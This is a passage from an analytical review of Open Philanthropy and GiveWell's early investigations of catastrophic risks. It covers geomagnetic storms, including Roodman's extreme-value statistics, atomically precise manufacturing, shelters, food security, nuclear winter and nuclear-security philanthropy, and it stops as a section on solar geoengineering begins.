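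This is better evidence than the survival record of early humans, because societies in the 1930s had factories, large cities and long-distance trade, and they kept growing without antibiotics. Losing the drugs could still kill a great many people, since much of modern surgery depends on them. Resistance could also make a pandemic worse, as Karnofsky suggested in his 2013 list, but a donor could address that danger through work on biosecurity.

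Berger also expected governments and other funders to do more as the problem became more pressing. They have time and reason to act on a slow, visible problem, so a donor interested in neglected catastrophes had less to add.

### The dispute over geomagnetic storms

A geomagnetic storm begins with an explosion on the sun that throws out a cloud of magnetised matter, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud reaches the Earth and its magnetic field lines up with the Earth's, the collision disturbs the Earth's field. A changing magnetic field induces a voltage, which is higher when the field changes faster. Long power lines carry the resulting currents into high-voltage transformers, which step voltages up or down and are at least the size of a garage. A current that is too strong saturates the transformer's magnetic core, and the stray magnetic field can overheat the wires and burn their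 insulation.

The worst fear is that one solar storm could destroy hundreds of transformers. There are few spares, and a new one takes 5 to 12 months to make and deliver within the United States. A continent could lose power for months or years, and hospitals, water treatment and food transport would then fail.

*Geomagnetic Storms*, published by Coefficient Giving, reports an estimate by John Kappenman, a consultant to the US government on geomagnetic storms. He put the chance of a storm that could cause what Berger called a "years-long global blackout" at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 each year. Other analysts were much less worried. In one model, a storm expected about once in 200 years cut power to roughly 10 per cent of Americans for between two weeks and two years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, thought a severe storm would probably damage only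 older transformers. The US Department of Homeland Security noted that the more extreme estimates all came from Kappenman.

Kappenman's figures imply a 39 to 63 per cent chance of a global disaster within a century, and he believed that devices to block the currents could protect the US grid for $1 billion. Hardly any philanthropists worked on the problem. If he was right, solar storms would have been one of the best causes on the list. When GiveWell finished its shallow investigation in May 2014, it guessed with low confidence that he was overstating the risk, but he was the only expert it had interviewed.

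That autumn Howie Lempel, who was taking over Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks, asked David Roodman to investigate. Roodman was a consultant who had just reviewed the research on how immigration affects wages. Karnofsky (2014), in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, described Roodman's job as writing "critical evidence reviews". Roodman was not a specialist in the subject, and admitted in *Geomagnetic Storms*, his first blog post on it, that he had never heard of the risk before. But he was skilled in statistics and habitually checked original sources. He published his findings, data and code in June 2015, by which time he had joined the staff.

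### How much stronger a storm could be

Roodman began with the strongest storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859. It produced auroras as far south as San Salvador but did little harm beyond disrupting telegraphs, because there were no power grids to damage. He wanted to know how much stronger it was than the storms that modern grids had survived.

The Dst index, a common measure of storm strength, tracks how far a storm weakens the Earth's magnetic field at low latitudes. Scientists estimate that the Carrington event would have reached 850 nanotesla. (The index is normally negative, but Roodman dropped the minus sign.) The highest value since records began in 1957 is 589, from the storm of March 1989. That storm shut down the Québec grid and disabled two large transformers, but the power company restored 83 per cent of the supply within nine hours.

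A near miss in July 2012 led to a similar estimate. A NASA probe measured a powerful coronal mass ejection that crossed the Earth's orbit but missed the Earth. Scientists calculated that if it had hit the Earth, it would have caused a storm of between 480 and 1,182 nanotesla, depending on how the magnetic fields lined up. Roodman concluded that the worst storms of the past 150 years were probably no more than twice as strong as those of recent decades.

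Kappenman had assumed that a once-in-a-century storm would be ten times as strong as the 1989 storm. He used a different measure of strength, the change in the magnetic field from one minute to the next, which determines the voltage in a power line. During the 1989 storm, the change peaked at 479 nanotesla a minute in Québec. A storm in May 1921 had reportedly produced 20 volts per kilometre in a Swedish telegraph line, and from that he inferred a change of about 4,800 nanotesla a minute.

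Roodman traced the figure of 20 volts per kilometre back through a 1992 conference paper, a 1961 article and the 1943 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a 1925 book by David Stenquist, a Swedish telegraph engineer. Stenquist estimated the voltage by looking at which lines had melted. His copper wires melted, which meant they had carried more than 2.5 amps. Their resistance was 2.5 ohms per kilometre, so the voltage must have been above 6.3 volts per kilometre. The iron lines, with a resistance of 8 ohms per kilometre, survived, so he ruled out 20 volts and estimated 10. After several rounds of copying, other writers reported 20 volts as an observation, though Stenquist had rejected it.

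Correcting the mistake halves Kappenman's figure for 1921 to about 2,500 nanotesla a minute. Roodman also objected that the 1921 figure was a peak at a single place, whereas the 479 figure was for a whole region. Single observatories had recorded 1,994 in Denmark in 1989 and 2,688 in Sweden in 1982, so the 1921 storm may have been no stronger than modern ones.

The distinction between a local peak and a regional level matters because losing one transformer is manageable. In Kappenman's scenario, extreme changes in the magnetic field struck a band across the United States and put 365 transformers at risk. Roodman looked at measurements from North America in 1972 and Scandinavia in 2003 and found changes of around 500 nanotesla a minute over wide areas, with much higher peaks in only a few places. The North American map relied on only 14 observatories, which could have missed other peaks. But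 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had also reviewed Kappenman's scenario in 2011 and did not find it plausible.

### The chance of another Carrington event

A 2012 paper by Riley in *Space Weather* gave the most widely quoted probability of another Carrington event, 12 per cent per decade. Over a century this would be 72 per cent. Good records cover only a few decades and include no storm that strong, so any such estimate has to extend a curve beyond the data and depends on the shape of that curve.

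Riley assumed a power law, in which extreme events are relatively common. Roodman used invented numbers to show that a power law and an exponential curve can give similar results for ordinary storms but very different results for the largest. Suppose that every storm measures at least 100 and half measure less than 200. If storms follow a power law, the share above a given strength can halve each time that strength doubles, so a quarter of storms exceed 400 and an eighth exceed 800. If they follow an exponential curve, the share halves with every additional 100 points, so an eighth exceed 400 and fewer than 1 in 100 exceed 800.

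To avoid choosing a curve in advance, Roodman used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare events. Above a high enough threshold, the tails of almost all distributions come to resemble one family of curves, called generalised Pareto distributions. For storms above a threshold u, the probability of exceeding strength x is:

(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ, which is estimated from the data, sets its shape. A negative ξ means storms have a maximum possible strength. As ξ approaches zero the curve becomes exponential, and a positive ξ gives it a fat tail like a power law's.

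Roodman took the hourly Dst readings from 1957 to 2014 and counted readings above 100 nanotesla as part of the same storm if they fell within 48 hours of each other. This gave him 373 storms, or about 65 a decade. He fitted the curve to those above 150 nanotesla and found that a storm had a chance of 0.0000516, about 1 in 19,000, of reaching the Carrington level. The chance of at least one in a decade is then:

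1 − (1 − 0.0000516)^64.6 = 0.0033, or 0.33 per cent

When he fitted a power law to the same storms, he got 17.6 per cent, so the choice of curve alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than 50. The generalised Pareto curve matched the strongest storms better. In all four of Riley's data sets, the most extreme events fell below his line.

| Estimate | Method | Chance per decade | 95% confidence interval |
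|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | Power law | 12% | Not reported |
| Roodman, following Riley | Power law | 17.6% | 9.4–31.8% |
| Love | One event in 153 years | 6.3% | 0.0–23.0% |
| Roodman | Generalised Pareto | 0.33% | 0.0–4.0% |

In another 2012 paper, Love ignored smaller storms and counted one Carrington event since 1859. Roodman objected that starting the count in the year of the event exaggerates how often such events happen. But his own data understate the frequency, because they begin almost a century later and leave out the largest storm known. He acknowledged this, and pointed out that at 0.33 per cent per decade, the chance of a Carrington event in the 20 decades since the Industrial Revolution would have been only about 6.6 per cent.

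The central estimate is also unstable. Roodman repeated the calculation in his full report, *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (2015), using a version of the index from the US Geological Survey. The central estimate fell to 0.001 per cent, while the upper limit hardly changed, at 4.1 per cent. Elsewhere in the report he put the central estimate at 0.266 per cent and the upper limit at 8.6 per cent, and advised readers to concentrate on the upper limit. An upper limit of 4.0 per cent per decade is equivalent to about 34 per cent per century, and 8.6 per cent per decade to about 59 per cent. Roodman gave good reasons to distrust the 12 per cent estimate, but he did not show that another Carrington event was unlikely. The more reassuring part of his work is the evidence that such a storm would be at most twice as strong as storms that grids have already survived.

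Later researchers have used his approach. *Extreme Value Analysis of Solar Flare Events* (2018) repeats the criticism that straight-line fits overstate the risk and applies extreme value theory to solar flares. The US Geological Survey fitted four curves, including the generalised Pareto, to the Dst record in *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities* (2019). All four described the record well, so it is evidently too short to determine the shape of the tail.

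### What a storm would do to transformers

Roodman then asked whether a storm twice as strong would do much more than twice the damage. He found this harder to answer, partly because a realistic test of a large transformer needs enough electricity for a small city. Manufacturers and power companies also had reasons not to share what they knew.

In *Coming Down to Earth*, Roodman (2015) found several experiments on transformers reassuring. Japanese engineers ran 200 amps through a scaled-down transformer, whose temperature rose by 110°C over 20 to 30 minutes and then levelled off. They judged that storms rarely produce currents this strong, and that these currents are too brief to shorten a transformer's life by much. Tests of full-sized transformers in Finland and Québec also went well. But the engineers in these experiments generally used steady currents, which only roughly approximate those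 in a storm, and they did not test worn equipment under a normal load.

Two engineers at the manufacturer ABB, Ramsis Girgis and Kiran Vedante, argued that most transformers would survive a strong solar storm because the storm would distort the current almost at once and trigger safety equipment, which would disconnect the transformers before they overheated. There might be a large blackout, but the grid could restart once the storm had passed. They based this on a computer model whose details ABB did not publish. ABB and the firms it had absorbed had built most of the high-voltage transformers in the United States, and Roodman was unwilling to rely on a manufacturer's word when so many lives were at stake.

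Some transformers had also failed days or months after a storm, which the experiments might not reveal. Transformers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey broke down ten days after the 1989 storm. In South Africa, which engineers had considered too close to the equator to be at risk, eight transformers began to deteriorate just after a storm in 2003 and failed weeks or months later. Kappenman's graphs showed that transformer failures in the United States rose after years of high storm activity, although Roodman could not obtain the data behind them. He suggested that moderate currents might be more dangerous than extreme ones, since they can damage a transformer without tripping the safety equipment. A very strong storm might cause hundreds of failures over the following year, or the failures might be spread out enough for power companies to cope.

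His best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was well under 1 per cent per decade. He still thought the problem deserved more attention, because a few million dollars of research might prevent trillions of dollars of damage. Engineers can run experiments on transformers, so he expected research funding to produce clearer answers here than in most of the social sciences. He stressed that this was his personal view and that Open Philanthropy would weigh storms against other causes.

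In early 2015, Open Philanthropy kept solar storms among its second-rank priorities while it waited for Roodman's results. It said it might pay for research on the robustness of electrical grids, but probably for nothing else until it knew how much damage a severe storm could do. Roodman's work made it more confident that Kappenman had overstated the risk. But the potential damage remained uncertain, and Roodman had not studied ways to limit it, so a funder still had no particular project to support.

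In months of work, Roodman uncovered a mistake about the Swedish telegraph lines that a shallow investigation would probably have missed, even with a few more interviews, because specialists had repeated it for decades. This work was possible because storms leave measurements, unlike most of the other risks on Open Philanthropy's list.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that factories small enough to fit on a desk could one day build objects by placing molecules in positions specified by a data file, a process called atomically precise manufacturing. These "nanofactories" would use common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and could also make more nanofactories. Drexler calculated that one could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than three hours. Ordinary nanotechnology, such as making carbon nanotubes, has none of these abilities, and the analysts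 knew of no argument that it could cause a global catastrophe.

Beckstead wrote up the investigation in Coefficient Giving's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), which found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had considered the question in 2006 without reaching a conclusion. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not think the calculations could reliably predict what future factories would do. Britain's Royal Society had dismissed a similar idea, molecular manufacturing, but its short discussion seemed to concern an older and more ambitious version of Drexler's proposal.

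Beckstead spoke to five people, who generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle but disagreed about how to develop it. Drexler wanted to begin with soft biological materials such as DNA and use them to build harder machines. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, agreed that soft materials were the more promising start but doubted that anyone could move from them to harder machines. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, preferred to start with microscopes that move individual atoms, but thought this method would only ever work for a limited range of materials.

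Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a dangerous form of the technology could arrive within a decade if funders invested heavily and researchers agreed on a method. Neither condition held, and the other three interviewees thought it was further away. Nearly everyone Beckstead consulted expected plenty of warning, because anyone who followed the field closely would see the necessary advances coming, unless a secret government programme made them. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was.

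The main danger was that nanofactories could use common materials to make weapons quickly and cheaply, perhaps including new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A country with a lead in the technology might gain a decisive military advantage, and its rivals might attack to prevent that. Terrorists could also use the factories. The better-known fear is "grey goo", in which tiny machines consume the Earth's resources to copy themselves. Drexler said this could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to design such machines deliberately. He and Phoenix thought other dangers were more likely and would come sooner.

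Almost nobody was working on these risks. The largest organisation in the field, the Foresight Institute, had an income of about $814,000 in 2013. Such neglect would normally count in a cause's favour, but Open Philanthropy judged that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk and that attention might grow as it matured. It also struggled to find anything useful to fund. Policy research would have little influence while scientists disagreed about whether the technology was possible. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but faster progress could make the danger arrive sooner. The remaining option was to monitor developments, at little cost.

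This reasoning depends heavily on the prediction of ample warning, and Open Philanthropy listed its confidence in that prediction as an open question. The evidence came from five people, and much of the write-up relied on Drexler, who had done much of the work in the field. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. Any resulting bias would probably have made the technology seem more important, so it is unlikely to explain the decision not to pursue it.

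Open Philanthropy kept following atomically precise manufacturing for a time. Coefficient Giving's *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016) records a conversation about a workshop on molecular 3D printing with Drexler and Marblestone, both of whom were among the original interviewees. The technology has not advanced enough since then to cast doubt on the decision. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato still placed it at an early stage in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024). The careers charity 80,000 Hours sometimes recommends work on the risks but considers them less urgent because so little money goes into developing the technology.

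### Disaster shelters

Shelters and food stores protect people from the effects of a disaster, whatever its cause. GiveWell paid Beckstead to study whether better shelters would help humanity recover from a global catastrophe, and he was fairly pessimistic. GiveWell found his conclusion persuasive, and Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) gives two reasons why.

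Humanity already has a good deal of protection. The United States and several other countries maintain bunkers for their governments. One private company claimed to have built more than 1,000 shelters with room for over 10,000 people, and another claimed that its Indiana shelter could support 1,000. At any given time, submarine crews and many people in remote places also have little contact with the outside world. Governments keep the details of their bunkers secret and the companies had a product to sell, so Beckstead could not establish how good this protection was.

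The stronger reason is that shelters would rarely prevent extinction, because they would have to protect the people inside from something that killed everyone outside. Most disasters that could cause extinction would probably kill the people in the shelters too, and most others would leave survivors even if there were no shelters. The one exception Beckstead found fairly convincing was an engineered pandemic, since people sealed inside a bunker might avoid infection. But he and GiveWell thought there were better ways to deal with that threat.

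Beckstead later argued that disasters short of extinction might matter just as much as extinction. His argument weakens the test that GiveWell applied to shelters, though perhaps not GiveWell's conclusion. If billions of people survived a disaster, a few thousand more in bunkers would make little difference unless they had skills or knowledge that the other survivors lacked.

### Food security

An asteroid, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could ruin harvests around the world, so a way of feeding people through several bad years would help after any of them, or after a disaster nobody had predicted. In early 2015, Open Philanthropy listed food security among the measures that could reduce several risks at once, alongside forecasting and better governance of new technologies.

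Open Philanthropy's staff did little research on food security and found "a lack of consensus on promising projects". Baum and Brocklebank, whom GiveWell had interviewed earlier, had suggested larger food stores but did not estimate the cost. Stores large enough to feed the world for several years would probably be far too expensive for a private donor, who might do more by paying for research into cheaper ways to produce food after a disaster. Open Philanthropy remained open to grants in this area but did not pursue it as a separate cause.

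## Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could kill far more people than most of the dangers described so far, and foundations had already spent decades trying to reduce the risk. GiveWell gave both facts as reasons to study the subject. Even a small reduction in the risk might be worth a great deal, and a new donor could learn from those already in the field, though their work might also leave it less to add.

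GiveWell published a first version of its findings in July 2013, for which its analysts spoke to three people, and a full version in September 2015, for which they spoke to 12. *A conversation with George Perkovich on June 6, 2013* (2013) contains GiveWell's notes of the earliest interview, with the director of nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In 2013 GiveWell concentrated on a global nuclear war and called it "extremely unlikely". In 2015 it also covered regional wars and called nuclear war "unlikely", without explaining the change.

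Berger had only the 2013 version when he compared the risks in 2014. Open Philanthropy left nuclear war out of its top three priorities in early 2015. By then, the staff had finished the interviews for the new version and probably most of the writing, but they did not publish it for another six months.

### The size of the danger

GiveWell left out accidents at power stations and attacks with "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, because a war between states could do much more damage. In 2014 nine countries had about 16,300 nuclear weapons. Russia had 8,000 and the United States 7,300, together 94 per cent of the total, although about 6,200 of these were no longer in military stockpiles. France, China and Britain had between 225 and 300 each, India and Pakistan about 100 each, Israel 80 and North Korea fewer than 10.

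A war between the United States and Russia would be the most destructive, though GiveWell thought it very unlikely at the time. GiveWell took its death estimates from a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress. By the report's estimates, an all-out war would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans (70 million to 160 million people) and 20 to 40 per cent of the Soviet population within 30 days. American losses were higher partly because the calculations assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first with most of its arsenal and the United States would retaliate with its surviving weapons.

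GiveWell did not check these figures, which could be too high or too low for 2015. The two countries had about three times as many weapons in 1979 as in 2015, although a smaller arsenal could still destroy the largest cities. The calculations stop after 30 days, so they leave out everyone who would later die of injuries, cold or hunger.

The people GiveWell interviewed generally thought a nuclear war was most likely in South Asia. Perkovich explained how one might start. After terrorists attacked the Indian parliament in 2001, India moved troops to the border but did not invade. Its generals then drew up a plan, known as Cold Start, to attack Pakistan within three days. Pakistan could not match India's conventional forces, so it pledged to answer any attack on its territory with a nuclear bomb. Perkovich thought this gave the region the lowest threshold for nuclear use in the world, and that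 another terrorist attack linked to Pakistan was reasonably likely.

India bombed targets inside Pakistan in 2019 and 2025, after attacks that it blamed on groups based there, and neither country used a nuclear weapon. Pakistan evidently did not mean its pledge literally. Still, two crises that ended safely are weak evidence of how often such a crisis would end in nuclear war.

GiveWell did not estimate the probability of a nuclear war, in South Asia or anywhere else, and listed it as an open question in both versions. Open Philanthropy did have rough odds for asteroids, volcanoes and solar storms. GiveWell believed that the risk of a global war had fallen a great deal since the Cold War. Erika Gregory, who directed a nuclear security project called N Square, told GiveWell that nuclear weapons were a greater threat than during the Cold War. GiveWell reported the disagreement and did not try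 to resolve it.

### From a regional war to a famine

A nuclear war between two countries could harm the rest of the world through smoke. Burning cities would produce soot, and if it rose above the rain clouds, rain could not wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight for years, leaving the ground darker and colder. In the early 1980s scientists predicted that a war between the superpowers would have this effect, which they called nuclear winter. From 2007 some of them applied the idea to smaller wars.

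Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado claimed in 2009 that a war between India and Pakistan would threaten about a billion people with starvation. GiveWell traced the scientific argument through three models:

1. **Smoke.** Toon and colleagues assumed 100 explosions over large cities. Each had a force of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. They estimated how much smoke the fires would send into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather.
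2. **Climate.** Robock and colleagues put this smoke into a climate model. In this kind of simulation, the Earth's surface cools by 1 to 2°C for five to ten years, and sunlight and rainfall also change.
3. **Crops.** Lili Xia and colleagues put the results of three climate simulations into a model of Chinese farming. Smaller harvests of rice, maize and wheat reduced the average Chinese diet by just over 10 per cent of its calories. Other researchers found that yields of maize and soybeans would fall in the American Midwest.

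None of these models calculates how many people would starve. The figure of a billion is roughly the number of people who already lived on marginal food supplies, and Robock and Toon published it four years before the study of Chinese crops. In 2013, Xia and colleagues similarly argued that countries would hoard grain and prices would rise, putting the world's 870 million undernourished people at high risk. GiveWell noted that most of the reasoning about human consequences took up only a few paragraphs.

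GiveWell guessed that a billion was too high and gave three reasons. One was that China had large food reserves, which the crop researchers themselves said would last about two years. In 2013 China held enough wheat for 167 days and enough rice for 119. It also stored more grain, relative to what it ate, than the world as a whole. If the wheat harvest fell by 35 per cent and the rice harvest by 15 per cent, as the researchers calculated, the wheat reserves would cover the shortfall for about 1.3 years and the rice reserves for about 2.2. But the cold would last at least five years, so the reserves would mainly delay the shortage.

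GiveWell also doubted that the crop model suited such an extreme event. As far as GiveWell could tell, the model did not account for how farmers and governments would adapt in a crisis.

The other reason was that people could slaughter livestock and eat the grain themselves. Animals eat several calories of feed for each calorie of food they provide. Carl Shulman, whom GiveWell cited, estimated that slaughtering the world's herds might supply about as much food as the world's grain stores. GiveWell expected that, over a longer period, higher prices would encourage farmers to use more land and raise fewer animals.

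The arguments about farming and livestock show that the world could probably grow enough food after a small nuclear war, but not that the poorest people could buy it. Xia and colleagues were mainly worried about hoarding and prices. The high prices that would encourage farmers to grow more would also put food out of reach of the people most likely to starve.

GiveWell looked much less closely at the larger danger of a war between the United States and Russia. It said that such a war might also cause a nuclear winter, and that hunger might then kill more people than the bombs, but that it had not explored this thoroughly.

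### Later research on nuclear winter

Open Philanthropy later paid for more research on these questions. In July 2016, Claire Zabel, one of its analysts, discussed nuclear winter with Robock (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In March 2017, it recommended a three-year grant of $2,982,206 for Robock and Toon to study which wars are plausible, how much would burn, and the effects on farming, the oceans and the world economy (Open Philanthropy, *Rutgers University Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling*). A second grant of $3 million was for the same research (Open Philanthropy, *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)*, 2020). Open Philanthropy also recommended $109,063 for a team at Penn State University to plan research on producing food with little sunlight.

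Later estimates were more alarming. A 2019 study of a war between India and Pakistan, cited in Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), predicted that the Earth's surface would cool by 2 to 5°C, rainfall would decline by 15 to 30 per cent, and recovery would take more than ten years. The study allowed for more powerful bombs than the 2007 papers did, so it does not show that those papers underestimated the effects of the same war. Toma added that other models found less cooling.

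In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues published estimates in *Nature Food* of how many people could die of famine after a nuclear war. They calculated that a war between the United States and Russia could produce 150 million tons of soot and that about 5 billion people could starve, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Alan Robock*. For a war between India and Pakistan, their estimates ranged from about 255 million deaths, with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, to more than 2 billion with more and larger bombs. This suggests GiveWell was probably right that a billion was too high for the 100-weapon war, but 255 million would still be about three times the number who died in the Second World War. The researchers also concluded that livestock could not make up for the lost crops in most countries, which counts against GiveWell's third reason.

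All these numbers depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, a step that GiveWell had not questioned. At Congress's request, a National Academies committee of experts reviewed the science in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), but did no new modelling. It found that nobody knows how high the smoke would rise or how well modern cities would burn, since their materials differ from those of cities that burned in the past. The height matters because soot could remain in the stratosphere for years but would disappear fairly quickly from the lower atmosphere. The committee also thought that countries at war would probably use about half of their weapons, rather than all of them as some earlier studies had assumed.

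The National Academies judged that uncertainty was greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about the effects on ecosystems and societies. This partly supports GiveWell, which had noticed the second of these weaknesses. The essay *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* likewise holds that the long-term effects will depend crucially on how food production adapts, and calls for field trials of crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions.

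In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) wrote that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted that the smoke would cause severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally disputed this. He suspected the laboratories of protecting their interests, since a strategy that relies on striking first makes less sense if a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. But he acknowledged that the scientists who developed the theory were not politically neutral either, and their motives cannot show how high the soot would rise. Open Philanthropy's two large grants went to the scientists who had made the original claim, so the results were unlikely to persuade the critics. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

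### Who was already paying

Governments spend far more on nuclear security than foundations do. For 2016 the agency that maintains the American stockpile requested $12.6 billion, including $1.9 billion to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. But governments paid for little independent research, advocacy or "track II diplomacy", in which policy analysts from different countries meet current and former officials. Foundations spent about $31 million a year on nuclear security between 2010 and 2012, according to consultants whom the Hewlett Foundation had hired. GiveWell believed that the total had changed little by 2015. It listed these main funders:

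| Funder | Approximate spending a year | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $10 million | US policy research and training |
| Carnegie Corporation | $10 million | US policy research, training and track II diplomacy |
| Ploughshares Fund | $8 million | Advocacy, mainly on Iran and the US nuclear budget |
| Stanton Foundation | $2.3 million | US policy research and training |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | $1 million to $2 million | Advocacy, mainly on Iran |

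The Hewlett Foundation, which had spent about $4 million a year, was leaving the field, and the Sloan Foundation had already left. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that raised most of its money from other sources, had a budget of $17 million to $18 million and worked mainly on keeping bomb materials away from terrorists. Governments also gave that work a high priority, so GiveWell saw less need for a new donor there.

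Most foundation money paid for policy research and training in the United States. GiveWell concluded that the largest gaps were in American advocacy and in work done in other countries. Several interviewees said that advocacy was short of money, but some of them worked for foundations that already supported it and had reason to want other funders to join them. Carl Robichaud was a more independent source, since he managed grants at the Carnegie Corporation, which did not fund political advocacy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014), he agreed that the field was strong in research and weak at influencing politicians.

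It was less clear that more advocacy would work. Robichaud credited public campaigning with helping to win approval for New START, a treaty that limited the number of warheads the United States and Russia could deploy. Robert Einhorn of the Brookings Institution was more sceptical, pointing out that the Senate had voted down a treaty to ban nuclear tests even though most Americans supported it. American advocates also had little influence over Russia. President Obama wanted further cuts but would not make them unless Russia did the same, and Robichaud thought even the best American campaign could not persuade President Putin.

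The gap in work outside the United States was larger but harder to fill. Robichaud said that India, China and Russia had little tradition of independent security research and might resent foreign money. He thought projects there could achieve more than American ones, but advised a new funder not to start with them. Perkovich had run a programme in the 1990s that brought together young Indian and Pakistani scholars, but it ended because the two governments made visas hard to get. American universities and think tanks already had many programmes about South Asia, where war seemed most likely, but the region was short of local researchers.

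### What philanthropy had achieved

The best evidence that a foundation could reduce the danger was the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, in which Congress agreed to help secure and dismantle the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. The MacArthur and Carnegie foundations had paid for a study of what might happen to those weapons. Benjamin Soskis, who wrote a history of the episode for GiveWell, concluded that the study did much to convince Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and then their colleagues, that the problem was urgent.

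The programme dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 498 of their launch sites, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 metric tons of chemical weapons. The warheads were about 16 per cent of the roughly 48,200 nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1991.

It is harder to tell how much of this the foundations caused. Robichaud believed that without them Congress would have acted much later, if at all, but he worked for one of them. Nunn also sat on Carnegie's board, which gave the researchers a connection few donors could expect to have, and the Soviet collapse was a rare opportunity. The example shows that research can matter a great deal when governments suddenly need a plan, but a donor might have to support researchers for decades before that happens.

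The Nuclear Threat Initiative spent $5 million to help return poorly guarded nuclear material from Serbia to Russia. Its president, Joan Rohlfing, told GiveWell that this had led to a US government programme that spent over $3 billion on similar projects in a decade, or $600 for every dollar the charity spent. The ratio exaggerates the charity's effect if the government would have spent some of that money anyway.

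### What happened after 2015

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced it would leave the field after a final round of $30 million in grants. Toma, who had worked for an association of peace and security funders, calculated that MacArthur had supplied about $15 million of the $47 million private donors gave each year. She expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, planned to give $10 million a year and had hired Robichaud to help run the programme. But Longview had been counting on money linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and it had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear policy in 2023.

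Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, puts the total after MacArthur's departure at about $30 million a year. That is almost the same as GiveWell's figure for 2015, though $30 million bought less in the 2020s. Toma's data gave a higher average for 2014 to 2020, either because donations had grown or because her association counted more kinds of grant. Open Philanthropy continued funding research on nuclear winter but did not replace MacArthur's support for policy work.

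MacArthur's departure may also be evidence about tractability. Evaluators it hired could not see a clear path from its work on bomb materials to its long-term goals. But they did not evaluate its other nuclear grants, so their report is a weak reason to dismiss the whole field.

Arms control has gone worse than GiveWell expected. In 2015 it saw the steady fall in American and Russian arsenals as a sign that progress might continue without more philanthropy. The world total kept falling, to just over 13,000 weapons in 2022, but Toma reported that the number ready for use had begun to rise. Ross wrote in 2025 that essentially every nuclear state was modernising or expanding its arsenal. New START's term ended on 5 February 2026. Toma had warned that the two countries could not extend it again and had no prospect of replacing it, which would leave them with no limits on their weapons and less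 information about each other's.

The advocates' main success of 2015 did not last either. Ploughshares and Skoll had campaigned for an agreement to restrict Iran's nuclear programme, and Joe Cirincione, the president of Ploughshares, had suggested to GiveWell in November 2014 that a donor could support such an agreement. Governments concluded one in July 2015. The United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president, and by 2022 Iran was, according to Toma, three to six weeks from having enough material for a bomb.

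GiveWell did not discuss research on how to stop a nuclear war from escalating, which Founders Pledge has since identified as a gap. Founders Pledge argues that a war between great powers would do disproportionately more harm than a limited one, so keeping a war small could prevent most of the damage. Foundations have mostly avoided the subject and concentrated on preventing any use of nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge admits that nobody knows whether leaders could control a nuclear war, and recommends the work largely because so few people have tried it.

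## Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would deliberately cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. GiveWell began looking into it while studying climate change. Many donors already funded work on cutting emissions, but hardly any paid for research on geoengineering, which might be crucial if warming turned out far worse than expected. GiveWell's analysts interviewed researchers in 2012 and 2013, attended part of a summer school at Harvard, and published a medium investigation in October 2013. In October 2015 they published a shorter report on governance, meaning the rules and institutions that would control research and use.

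### How it would work

The best-studied method is to inject sulphates into the stratosphere, imitating the effect of a large volcanic eruption. Sulphur dioxide from an eruption forms a haze of tiny particles there that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines lowered the average global temperature in 1992 by about 0.5°C. The cooling after an eruption lasts only one to three years, so people would have to keep replacing the haze. Another proposal is to spray saltwater into clouds over the ocean, which would brighten them as exhaust from cargo ships already does.

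Solar geoengineering would probably be fast and cheap. GiveWell's *Governance of solar radiation management* (2015) cites a National Research Council report that put the cost of offsetting the warming from carbon dioxide at no more than a tenth of the cost of decarbonising the world's economy. That estimate excludes the costs of monitoring and of compensation for any damage.

Solar geoengineering would not replace emission cuts, because carbon dioxide would keep building up and the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. If the injections ever stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise within a decade or two to nearly what they would have been without them, and this rapid warming could do more harm than gradual warming. The haze could also damage the ozone layer, which thinned by about 3 per cent after Pinatubo erupted, and might weaken the Asian monsoon. GiveWell found no research on how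 many people such changes would harm.

### The risk of extreme warming

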